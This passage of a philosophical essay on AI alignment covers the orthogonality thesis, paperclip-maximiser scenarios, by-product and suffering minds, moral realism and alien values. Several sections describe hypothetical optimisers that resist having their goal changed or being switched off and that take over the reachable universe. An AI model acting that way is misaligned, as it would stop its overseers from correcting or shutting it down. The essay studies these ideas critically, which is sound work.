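Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. One is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it found it. If its goal also assigns the correct value to the other attributes, any increase in its score makes the human better off. This is difficult because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

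Their other remedy lets the human check on the robot at regular intervals and either change its goal or switch it off. If the robot may do anything between checks, the human's safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy any amount of one thing for a tiny gain in another. The human can do better with a robot that never wastes resources, by asking for whatever currently matters most per unit of resources, letting the robot improve it a little, and then choosing again. With 90 units of a and 10 of b, the human would ask for more b and stop the robot near an even split, which would raise the value from 30 to 50. The human never has to write down a complete goal, but the robot must not change the world faster than the human can react. It must also let the human change its goal, which a powerful optimiser with a fixed goal would have a reason to prevent.

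## Minds created as a by-product

An optimiser whose goal leaves out conscious experience might still produce a good deal of it. It would need workers to run its mines, laboratories and probes, and some of them might be able to feel. A universe of paperclips would then also contain experiences, which could make it better or worse than an empty one. The optimiser's goal would give it no reason to prefer either outcome, and it would build conscious workers only if they did the job more efficiently than unconscious ones.

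### Whether optimising takes a mind

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that steering the world towards a goal doesn't require consciousness. He imagines a machine that produces a random sequence of actions and then checks for a particular outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips. If the outcome doesn't occur, the machine resets time and tries another random sequence. It never plans, learns or thinks. Yet anyone living in the history that succeeds would seem to face a brilliant strategist. Factories would go up, probes would leave for other galaxies, and every attempt to switch the machinery off would fail.

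The example proves that nobody can infer that a system has experiences just because it reliably reaches a goal. It proves much less about machines that somebody could build. The time machine can succeed without thinking because its failed attempts have no consequences. If success depended on getting 1,000 two-way choices right, it would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts on average. A real optimiser gets one attempt, so it has to model the world, compare plans and learn, which are the activities that might involve consciousness. The successful history might also contain minds, since something still has to run its factories. Soares accepts that nobody could build the time machine and uses it only to show what is possible in principle.

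Soares has other reasons for thinking that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history. People readily see minds where there are none, even in stick figures. And two creatures can behave alike without the same thing going on inside them. Suppose that what mattered morally was silently saying "I sneezed" after every sneeze. You do it, and all your friends report doing it. A dog sneezes for the same evolutionary reasons as you do, but that wouldn't show that the dog says anything to itself. This is a good reason not to infer feelings from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the feelings are absent. Soares admits that he hasn't set out the model of consciousness behind his estimates.

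In a 2024 article, the researcher Matthew Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in any mind that is complex enough. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, but their last common ancestor with humans was a simple flatworm more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once. Barnett adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information, not by what it is made of. In global workspace theory, for instance, a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all its other processes, and a machine could do something similar.

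Rohin Shah replied that this evidence covers only minds that evolved. An animal has to learn and act with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may be part of how it does both. AI training usually relies on a separate procedure to adjust the system, and the system itself never receives the score. Shah gave perhaps a 20% chance that something like this is right, and called the number "very made-up".

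A superintelligent optimiser could also redesign its workers as often as it liked. Evolution produced octopuses and humans through blind search within the limits of biology, whereas the optimiser would keep whichever designs worked best for the least energy. Nobody knows whether those designs would be conscious.

### Barnett's comparison with a human future

Barnett's argument concerns total utilitarians, who rank futures by the total welfare of everyone in them. They don't care whose welfare it is, so a happy or satisfied machine counts as much as an equally happy or satisfied person. Barnett imagines a civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who take satisfaction in every new paperclip. He compares their wish for paperclips with a person's wish for a luxury watch, which is no more worthy in itself but still does the person some good when it comes true.

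Barnett then asks what humans would do with the universe instead. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would probably go on to build something, so a total utilitarian has to compare two futures that may both contain minds. Barnett doesn't think the human future is obviously better. Few people are utilitarians, and most would rather preserve a wild habitat than replace it with data centres full of happy minds. Apart from having children, people seldom create conscious beings for their own sake, and they breed far more animals for food. He expects people with obedient AI to spend most of their resources on themselves, and a small, very rich human population might have less total welfare than an enormous population of poorer machines. In either future, whether the workers were conscious would depend largely on what was efficient.

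Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of making AI share human preferences is very uncertain and might be close to neutral. He still supports that work, mainly for the sake of people alive now.

His comparison is more persuasive for a society of many machines than for a single optimiser. An agent with one fixed goal seems to have only one preference. If each satisfied agent counts equally, a paperclip maximiser that fills 20 billion galaxies adds only as much welfare as one contented person. A preference utilitarian could say that its satisfaction grows with its territory, but would need a reason to think so. Otherwise, nearly all the welfare in its universe has to come from its workers. One of Barnett's readers made the related point that most people who expect disaster from such an AI don't picture anything they would call a civilisation.

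### Value that nobody aims at

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that nearly all the value in the future would come from agents who set out to create it. He expected only a tiny part of computing power to go into economic production, and only some of that to involve minds that matter. Those minds would also hold much less value per unit of computing than minds designed to live as well as possible, because a worker's mind has to be good at its work and any happiness it feels is a side effect.

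Greenblatt argues that this doesn't assume people would be unusually generous with the universe, because they could trade. Suppose that people with 10% of the wealth want to use vast amounts of computing for the good of others, and people who compete for status hold the rest. The status seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, neither of which takes much computing. The altruists could then buy most of the computing cheaply.

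Barnett objected that Greenblatt was dismissing selfish consumption too quickly. A utilitarian should value an intensely happy experience equally whether a being gives it to itself or someone else provides it out of kindness. Greenblatt accepted that motives don't matter in themselves, but thought that the number of beings does. There are only about 10¹⁰ humans, and selfish beings have little reason to create the vast populations that a total utilitarian hopes for. Barnett also suggested that AIs might be more utilitarian than people because they might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, but Shah pointed out that they might equally lack the intuitions that support it.

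Shah used a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose there are a million possible moral values, one of which is utilitarianism, and humanity divides its resources equally among 1,000 of them. Some humans are utilitarians, so utilitarianism is one of the 1,000 and gets a thousandth of the resources. Suppose an AI also divides its resources equally among 1,000 values, but picks them at random from the million. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including utilitarianism, which would then get a thousandth of the resources, so on average utilitarianism gets a millionth. Humans do a thousand times better by utilitarian standards, although hardly any of them are utilitarians.

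Barnett asked whether Shah should then fear the next generation of humans too, given that utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah said he would worry a little, but that he has much more in common with future people than with an AI whose values he doesn't know.

Barnett was writing about AIs that people are likely to build, which he expects to pick up many human moral concepts. Greenblatt's reply is much harder to answer when the goal is random, because a random goal is very unlikely to aim at anyone's welfare. That leaves only welfare produced by accident. In 2018, Christiano made a similar point about an AI whose goal is to make certain objects that happen to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He thought that even this would probably produce too little value to matter, because nobody would be optimising for that value.

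Whether it really is too little depends on the comparison. Suppose that accidental minds use 1% of all the computing in the universe, and that each unit of computing they use produces a thousandth of the value it could have produced at best. The universe then achieves this share of its potential:

0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

That is nearly worthless compared with the best possible future, but with about 20 billion galaxies in reach, it equals the value of 200,000 galaxies put to the best possible use. Even if both fractions were only one in a million, the total would equal the value of about two billion star systems at their best, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy.

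The figures are invented, and for some goals they are too high. A paperclip maximiser would need few workers once it had finished building, so the 1% might apply for only a short part of its history. An optimiser that calculates digits of pi would keep its computers running, but would use nearly all of them for arithmetic. If the accidental minds were miserable, the total would be negative, and by the same calculation their suffering would be enough to cancel out the value of 200,000 perfect galaxies.

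### Workers that suffer

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, explain how an optimiser with no interest in suffering could cause more of it than there has been in Earth's history. Animals feel pain because it makes them avoid injury, and since evolution found this method, it may be the simplest one available. An optimiser might therefore make its robots and software agents feel pain if that were the most efficient way to control them. Humans evolved some sympathy for one another, but the reasons for that may not apply to a machine that has no equals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* calls such suffering "incidental", meaning that it is an unintended result of pursuing some other large goal.

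Sotala and Gloor give a reason to doubt that the workers' pleasures would balance their pains. They draw on a psychologist's theory that good and bad feelings serve different purposes. Each bad feeling prompts a fairly specific response. For example, fear makes an animal flee and disgust makes it spit something out. Joy makes an animal play, which builds strength, skills and friendships that may be useful later. An optimiser that gave its workers all their supplies and wanted to keep control of them would have little use for workers who built up their own resources, so it might keep the bad feelings and leave out the joy. This is speculative, because it relies on one theory of human emotion and assumes that artificial workers would resemble animals.

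The optimiser might also create minds to study them. It could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. It could also re-run the evolution of life on Earth, including all the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how likely it was to meet aliens. Bostrom calls this kind of mistreatment "mind crime". Suffering would be harder to remove from a faithful simulation of an animal than from a robot, because the suffering may be part of what the optimiser wants to predict. But a less detailed model might give the same answer with less computation, and the optimiser would then prefer it.

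It is an open question whether the workers would need pain. Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, asks whether suffering must be part of any advanced artificial mind or is just a result of how evolution made us. An agent that understands what fire would do to it can keep away without feeling burns. For this reason, the reader who doubted the word "civilisation" thought that clever minds might not need pain, but that fear and stress could still be useful to them. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds that run on "gradients of bliss", moving from pleasant states to even more pleasant ones without suffering. If that works, an optimiser could have workers that never suffer, but it would choose the blissful design over the painful one only if the blissful design performed better or used fewer resources.

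### Telling whether a simple process is happy

The amount of suffering also depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering takes an elaborate model of oneself, few of the optimiser's workers may be capable of it. The essayist Brian Tomasik takes seriously the possibility that much simpler processes can suffer. In Reducing Suffering's *What are suffering subroutines*, he treats subroutines, the parts of a program that each do one job, as little agents with very simple goals that differ from humans only in degree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) gives automated stock trading as an example of a present-day system that might be at least somewhat conscious. But Tomasik says he feels little sympathy for today's software, and he is undecided about how much such processes matter.

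Even if these minds matter, it is hard to tell whether they are doing well or badly. Tomasik gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path through a network. It might be happy because it nearly always succeeds, or frustrated because it spends almost all of its running time without having found the path. Its estimates also keep improving, which might count as steady progress. In another of his examples, 20 programs write to the same part of a disk, one after another. If each wants its own data to stay there, 19 of them fail, but if each only wants the disk to hold some data, they all succeed.

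Pleasure and pain are hard to identify even in programs that learn from rewards, where one could call positive rewards pleasure and negative rewards pain. Suppose a program chooses between an action that earns +5 and one that earns −8. Adding ten to each reward makes them +15 and +2, and the program still makes the same choice. The minus sign has gone, but we can't tell from the program's behaviour whether any pain went with it. Tomasik compares this with asking whether a boulder on a beach is a chair or a table. The boulder fits both words slightly, and only more context, such as a backrest or a tablecloth, would make one fit better.

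Tomasik suggests adding up all the interpretations, each weighted by how well it fits. If frustrating a creature's goals is worth −100 when the description fits perfectly, and it fits a certain simple process only to a degree of one in a million, then each frustrated process counts as −0.0001. A total of 10²⁰ such processes would come to −10¹⁶. One critic replied that the same could be done for hiccups. This is a good objection because the huge total depends entirely on the guess of one in a million, and would be zero if the right figure were zero. Tomasik says that assigning these figures is the hard part, and that it is partly a moral judgement.

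### How different theories judge the result

A hedonist adds up the pleasures and subtracts the pains. Suppose the accidental minds spend 60% of their time in pleasure worth +1 and 40% in pain worth −1, for an average of +0.2. If their pains were twice as intense, the average would be −0.2. People who run a society have some reason to keep pleasure ahead of pain, since they live in it, but an indifferent optimiser has none.

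In 2012 Carl Shulman gave hedonists a reason for hope about the future in general. Matter could be arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, or as much suffering. If the two are equally efficient, and civilisations are even slightly more inclined to produce the pleasure, it could outweigh everything else. In the earlier example, using 1% of the universe's computing for the best possible minds would outweigh all the accidental ones by a thousand to one. Sotala and Gloor note that this pleasure is lost if a single ruler without compassion prevents anyone from making such minds. A single optimiser would also have less reason to produce suffering on purpose, because it would have few rivals to threaten with it. The total of pleasure minus suffering is therefore likely to be nearer zero than in the best or worst futures that agents who care about experience could create,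 but Shulman's argument no longer helps to determine whether it is positive or negative.

The optimiser's universe may be better according to preference-based theories. The optimiser could design workers that want only to do their jobs, and their preferences would be satisfied as long as they did those jobs. On some versions of these theories, that would be good even if the workers felt nothing. However, the optimiser would shut them down once they were no longer useful. If they also wanted to keep running, perhaps because this desire had made them protect themselves from damage, the shutdown would frustrate that desire in every one of them.

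Suffering-focused theories give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. On some, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture, so one mind suffering that badly could outweigh any number of contented workers. On others, happiness is valuable only because it means that nobody is suffering, and never coming into existence is not bad. The accidental minds could then make the universe worse than an empty one, but never better. On this second kind of theory, there would also be nothing to regret in galaxies of lifeless paperclips, apart from the harm to those alive when the optimiser took over.

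Such a person might even prefer the paperclips to a utopia. Tomasik points out that a paradise of simulated humans could contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories, because human brains are complicated and simulating them might involve many processes that suffer unnoticed. He adds that the paperclip maximiser might produce as much suffering by running many evolutionary simulations. He thinks that, for anyone who cares a lot about such simple processes, the total amount of computation might predict future suffering better than how humanely a civilisation treats its more advanced minds.

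## An optimiser that questions its own goal

Every case so far assumes that the optimiser never changes its goal. But a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could read all of moral philosophy and write better books on the subject. It seems odd that such a mind would go on making paperclips without noticing that they don't matter. If it did notice, and stopped, the universe might still turn out well even though the optimiser's original goal was random.

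### What would have to be true

This hope depends on three conditions:

1. Some things are good or bad whatever anybody happens to want. This view is called moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would find out which things those are.
3. Finding out would make the agent act accordingly, even against the goal it started with.

If the first condition fails, there are no moral truths for the optimiser to notice. It could know everything about human suffering and make no mistake in keeping its goal. If the second fails, moral truths exist but the optimiser may miss them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions a view on which goodness is a property of conscious experiences, and people tend to recognise it by having those experiences. On that view, an optimiser that felt nothing would lack the main evidence about what is good. If the third fails, the optimiser could prove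 that it ought to stop making paperclips and still carry on making them.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accepts something like the second condition without the third. He thinks that a superintelligence could easily surpass people at ethics, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would choose its motivations.

Philosophers disagree about the third condition. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it. Externalists think that a person can make the judgement and not care. If internalists are right, the optimiser is more likely to reform, but it still might not. It could avoid forming moral beliefs if it expected them to interfere with its goal. It could also learn exactly what moral people would say about any act without making the judgement itself,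 much as an atheist can know what a religion forbids.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Calling the AI a "genuine moral agent" seems to assume the third condition. The paper also points out that people can break moral laws, though not physical ones, and that this is why we can blame them. An AI that knew the moral law could presumably break it too.

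Still, even a small chance that all three conditions hold matters a lot. Suppose someone gives the first a 50% chance, the second 70% if the first is true, and the third 30% if both are. The chance of all three is then about 10%, compared with about 10⁻³⁰ for drawing a good goal at random if a good goal takes 100 bits to specify. Anyone who takes this kind of moral realism seriously should therefore be much less certain that a random goal would end badly.

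### Judging a new goal by the old one

The main argument against the third condition is that an agent needs some standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is its present goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two choices by how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would produce 10⁴⁰ paperclips and switching would produce a few thousand, it keeps its goal.

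The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine couldn't look beyond its goal and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier", which already includes a measure of worth.

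This is right, but partly by definition. A machine built to make paperclips might not be a true paperclip maximiser. That possibility hardly matters for random goals, because the claim already assumes an agent with one fixed utility function. A randomly drawn utility function could include a clause about worthier goals, but the program would also need to define worth, which takes extra bits.

Häggström allows for some exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. Giving in would leave more paperclips, so the maximiser does better by its own standard if it obeys. But if it had even a one-in-a-million chance of escaping and making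 10⁴⁰ paperclips, refusing would be worth 10³⁴ paperclips on average, and it would refuse. Threats like this can change an agent's goal only to what the stronger party wants, which may be no better than paperclips.

The argument is much weaker for an agent whose goals are vague or inconsistent. A machine might want to make paperclips and also to protect forests, but have no settled view of how many paperclips a tree is worth. Because its present goals don't include a rate, it could adopt a thousand or a million without giving up anything it wanted. People are often in this position, which may be why reflection changes us as much as it does. A confused machine could likewise improve a great deal by thinking about its goals, but it could also settle on a rate at which forests hardly count.

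### Would a silly goal survive?

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel argued about a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel, who was designing the general AI system OpenCog, called this goal stupid. Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), asked what "stupid" could mean here, since the goal might be stupid by Goertzel's standards but sensible by the machine's.

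Goertzel answered with a rough test in which a highly intelligent system interacts freely with the world and can revise its top-level goals in the light of experience. He thought it very unlikely that such a system would end up with the Mickey Mouse goal. He argued that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computing power compared with other intelligent processes, so any real mind would run partly on processes that don't aim at its stated goal. As these processes interacted with the world, the mind might drift away from some goals and towards others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and added that Muehlhauser had none to show that a single-minded superintelligence was possible.

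Before Goertzel proposed this test, Muehlhauser had argued, citing Omohundro, that a machine with the Mickey Mouse goal would be unlikely to change it. Goertzel's argument is more persuasive about a machine's early life, before it understands itself well enough to notice that it is drifting. But drift does not necessarily improve a goal. If a random goal drifts at random, the result is another random goal. If the world favours some goals over others, it probably favours those that help their owners survive and spread, such as the Locusts' sole goal of expansion.

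A reader of Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the orthogonality thesis, raised a subtler objection. To improve itself beyond a certain point, a machine may need to solve philosophical problems, such as which decision theory to use. Its skill at philosophy might also lead it to question its goals. Philosophers tend to dislike anything arbitrary, and perhaps the ultimate philosopher would decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

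Armstrong answered that some decision theories may be worse than others without any being the best, just as some sets of mathematical axioms contradict themselves but no set is the best. He also thought that progress in this area had taught people how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. Another participant added that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve any goal, whereas avoiding arbitrary goals helps only an agent that already objects to them. Armstrong accepted that the objection was slight evidence against his view, but said he was claiming only that this sort of convergence was very unlikely, not impossible.

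Will Newsome, another participant in these online debates, suggested that all evolved agents might want the same things after enough reflection. A philosophically sound AI might then arrive at something like human values without treating humans as the source of its values. He argued that the patient, impartial side of a person's mind would gradually prevail over the impatient side. A critic replied that an agent's patience does not indicate what it is working towards, and another asked why species that evolved under different pressures should want the same things. Even if Newsome was right about evolved agents, an optimiser with a random goal is not one of them, and it would still need a reason to care about what they agreed on.

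### A goal that has to be learned

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximise paperclips" is much vaguer than it sounds. Do staples count? Do paperclips 20 nanometres long count, although they couldn't hold ordinary paper? Would anything still count as a paperclip if the machine had turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips? No programmer could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

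This creates a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason to change its final goal, the reason must come from a deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary, and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen's solution is coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and goals until they fit together. He thinks this standard is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself. But coherence may not be enough to make a machine good, since it seems possible to imagine a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

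Petersen therefore adds an argument about personal identity. A machine that can copy and rewrite itself can't clearly distinguish its future self from its descendants, so it must plan for them all as parts of one continuing project. Petersen argues that the same reasoning applies to its past, so it should see itself as continuing its designers' project. It would then ask why they wanted paperclips, and make useful ones. The designers were themselves continuing other people's projects, so the machine would end up looking for a goal that fits with everybody's. Petersen thinks this search is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

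He also questions Bostrom's use of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman with the same indifference, called Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She doesn't look like a superb planner with one odd preference. This is a good reply to Bostrom's example, but it doesn't count against the paperclip maximiser, which wants the same thing every day.

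The argument is weakest where it extends the machine's concern from its descendants back to its designers. The machine has a reason to look after its descendants because they will make paperclips, but serving its designers' wider purposes would usually mean making fewer. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, but few take this as a reason to have as many children as possible.

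Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because his argument requires several plausible claims to all be true. His summary lists six. If they were independent and each was 82% likely to be true, all six would be true about 30% of the time. He also concedes that the argument may not apply to simple goals, such as maximising the number of objects with an exact shape, size and alloy. Goals drawn from short programs are like this, since the program already scores every outcome and leaves nothing to interpret. Petersen's argument therefore applies mainly to machines whose designers describe a goal loosely. His later paper *Machines learning values* (2020) still treats how any system could learn its final values as an unsolved problem.

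### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the conclusion of the usual argument for danger from AI doesn't follow, because its two premises are about different kinds of intelligence. One premise is that superintelligent AI is realistic and would be out of human control. They think this concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. They accept both premises when read this way.

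They also deny that using one meaning throughout would repair the argument. A generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals, and people who do this sometimes revise them and act on the new ones. Showing that a machine never would requires a substantial new argument. But a purely instrumental machine might never become a threat. Programs that play Go far better than any human contain no information about the world beyond the board. They see no reason why a program that could work out that it can't win once somebody switches it off couldn't also work out that killing people is bad.

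Häggström replies by separating the thoughts a machine can consider from those it will accept. A superintelligence can consider the idea that the Moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it *less* likely to believe this, because it is false. It would accept that somebody could stop it winning by switching it off, because that is true. Whether "killing people is bad" is true depends on what "bad" means. If it means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement is false whenever killing people leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means "causes suffering", the machine could agree and not care. The statement would change what the machine does only if it were objectively true and also motivated whoever believed it, which again requires the three conditions. Häggström leaves open whether moral realism is true.

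I think the paperclip story needs only instrumental intelligence, as long as the machine can apply it to the whole world and not just to a board game.

Human flexibility is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people seldom have one clear goal to protect. Häggström suggests that we search for the meaning of life partly because we can't tell what our final goals are.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends the separation between intelligence, the ability to work within a given goal, and wisdom, the ability to question whether the goal deserves pursuing. The distinction is useful, but defining the two separately doesn't settle whether real machines with one would lack the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic", arguing that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence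 always comes with values. That is a good reason to doubt that evolution would produce a paperclip maximiser, but it doesn't rule one out, because maximising paperclips is also a value, though a very strange one.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Much of this disagreement is about probability. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel grants that Bostrom's version of the orthogonality thesis may be true in principle. He proposes an "interdependency thesis" instead, which says that in the actual world, how intelligent a system is strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. He objects that Bostrom gives no evidence for his claim that a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare. Goertzel argues that calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence, so a machine might well lose that goal on the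 way to becoming superintelligent. One reader replies that some people happily devote years to pi, inventing algorithms and building special computers for it.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict Goertzel's. If a thousand designs for a superintelligence would work and only one would maximise paperclips, paperclip maximisers are possible, even if nobody ever picks that design. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2016. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but called this a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is. He thought a case for worry would have to show a real chance that AIs will be dangerous. Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses other writers of defending the claim about possibility and then relying on one about likelihood.

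Tarsney takes the orthogonality thesis to mean that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, including human welfare or the objective moral good. He draws the suitably modest conclusion that, before switching on a very capable agent, nobody should be *extremely* confident that its goals are safe.

When a goal is drawn at random, the draw sets the probability of each goal. Goertzel's thesis could still change the odds among superintelligent machines, because some goals might make it harder for a machine to become superintelligent. If machines with worthless goals were a thousand times less likely to succeed than machines with good ones, the odds of a good goal among those that succeeded would rise from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁷. For good goals to be as common as worthless ones among those machines, the factor would have to be about 10³⁰ instead of a thousand.

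### Whether reflection leads to the same place

Agents that do revise their goals may still end up with very different ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which is mainly about humans on this question, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it. They mean a motivation to do whatever is best, even if that turns out to be something unexpected. Someone who would keep helping the poor after learning that something else was better doesn't have this motivation.

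They think that if moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but less likely to act on them. The correct view would probably seem very weird to most people, even alien. Some would learn it and not care, and others would prefer not to learn it. If moral realism is false, morality may be closer to what each person already wants, but different people have little reason to agree. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree about what pleasure is and what kind of brain produces it most efficiently.

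People agree about a lot today, but their views may later diverge, like Alexander's train lines. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Advice from a superintelligence could correct their factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but they might still start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting on them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that readers who find moral realism confusing ask whether humans, aliens and AIs would all converge on the same moral views under the right conditions, or whether only agents that start with similar views would. A paperclip maximiser would give up its goal only in the first case. But any moral truth that could convince a paperclip maximiser should easily convince humans, who already care about many of the right things. Anyone who expects the maximiser to give up its goal should therefore also expect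 human moral disagreements to disappear with enough thought, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give good reasons to doubt that they would.

They are more hopeful about partial convergence, in which a minority finds the correct view and trades with everyone else. The minority might control as little as a millionth of the power. Like the altruists in Greenblatt's example, it could give up a little to get whatever the others cared little about, such as distant galaxies. Arguments like this helped raise MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. But a single optimiser that already controls the reachable universe, and wants all of it for paperclips, would have no reason to trade, because no one else would have anything to offer it.

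## The goals of a random alien species

Yudkowsky's claim in *Value is Fragile* applies to alien civilisations as well as to machines with random goals, and many people treat the two as the same. Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, complains that people usually picture a badly designed AI as a paperclip maximiser with preferences that are either "alien-like" or random. But an alien species would get its goals from natural selection, not from a draw among short programs, and that might make some good things much more common.

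### Martians and Babyeaters

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked about the Martians, who would presumably find worth in a Martian future. Another answered that paperclip maximisers would find worth in paperclips too. This is right, since any agent will like a future that satisfies its goals. The second reader added that human values can include valuing non-humans, and that humans would want to keep the Martians around if the Martians were people and either did something interesting with their civilisation or did no harm.

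That reply is a problem for Yudkowsky because of his own story *Three Worlds Collide*, as a later reader noticed. In the story, human explorers meet the Babyeaters, who eat most of their own children and think it virtuous, and the Superhappies, who want to abolish all pain. Neither species inherited anything from human morals, yet the humans want to save the Babyeater children, which nobody would feel about a heap of pebbles.

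Others objected that a story is not evidence about real aliens, and one took the aliens to stand for disagreements among humans. The critic accepted this and restated the point without the story, arguing that an octopus's life matters less than a human's but more than a microscopic paperclip, and that animals that feel pleasure and pain will probably evolve repeatedly. Anyone who thinks other species are worthless also has to say when human ancestors began to have worth, and whether *Homo erectus* had any.

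The participants then discussed a future in which humans die out and intelligent octopuses develop art, music and science. One participant thought this future would contain nothing of value because no humans would be left to value it. Another would have given something up to get the octopuses instead of an empty Earth. The first view seems mistaken, because people alive now can care about what happens after they are gone. The first participant also gave a better reason, that a future matters less the less it resembles what one values now. But resemblance comes in degrees, so on this view the octopuses should count for something.

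Whether an alien's welfare matters to us is a separate question from whether the alien shares our values. The Babyeater children matter even though their parents' values are horrifying. Conversely, a species might love music and science as we do but feel nothing, and its civilisation could please us without containing any welfare.

### Whose standard is it?

Soares (2023), in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, defends the human standard against the charge that it is narrow-minded. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but he also wants everyone to have ice cream they enjoy, and wants aliens to have whatever satisfies them. He would welcome a future filled with strange minds having fun in ways he could hardly understand. This broader wish is cosmopolitan, but Soares points out that it is still a human wish. People may hope that an alien ant-queen gets what she wants, but their hope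 gives her no reason to hope the same for them.

Soares also denies that being cosmopolitan means averaging everybody's goals. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, a 2022 essay that his colleague Rob Bensinger expanded from a draft and their conversations, he imagines ant-people who are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a species without advanced technology. A good cosmopolitan cares about both species and tries to trade with the ant-people for the Fuzzies' safety. A cosmopolitan shouldn't care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people, who don't care about them at all.

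This answers the charge that the standard favours humans, since anyone can benefit from it, but not the complaint that humans chose it. Soares accepts that they did and thinks there is no alternative. He argues that even if somebody found a different set of values written in the stars, people would still need a reason of their own to follow it. A moral realist would disagree, but the Martians gain little from the complaint, since their standard is just as local as ours.

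However, the defence weakens the original claim, because the more kinds of life a cosmopolitan welcomes, the harder it is to believe that a future without human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". Whether that is true depends on what aliens are like.

### What evolution might supply

Like animals on Earth, aliens would probably evolve to want some useful things for their own sake. An animal that explores only when it has worked out the benefit will miss most of what exploring could teach it, so an intelligent species may well be curious by nature. Parents will probably be attached to young that need long care. Many species may also feel pleasure and pain.

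Even partial overlap could greatly change the odds. Suppose, as before, that a good future takes 100 bits to specify, which gives a random program a chance of about 10⁻³⁰. If evolution reliably supplied 90 of those bits to any intelligent social species, about one species in a thousand would get the other ten right by luck. If it supplied only 50, the chance would be about 10⁻¹⁵. Nobody knows how many bits evolution supplies, and we can't work it out from a single example.

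Soares suspects that concern for outsiders depends on a lucky combination of circumstances. Our ancestors' success depended on people besides their relatives, they weren't clever enough to calculate what each favour would bring them, and they developed too quickly for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. A species that lived only among close kin, or that could calculate every favour exactly, might never have come to care about strangers. Soares tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly.

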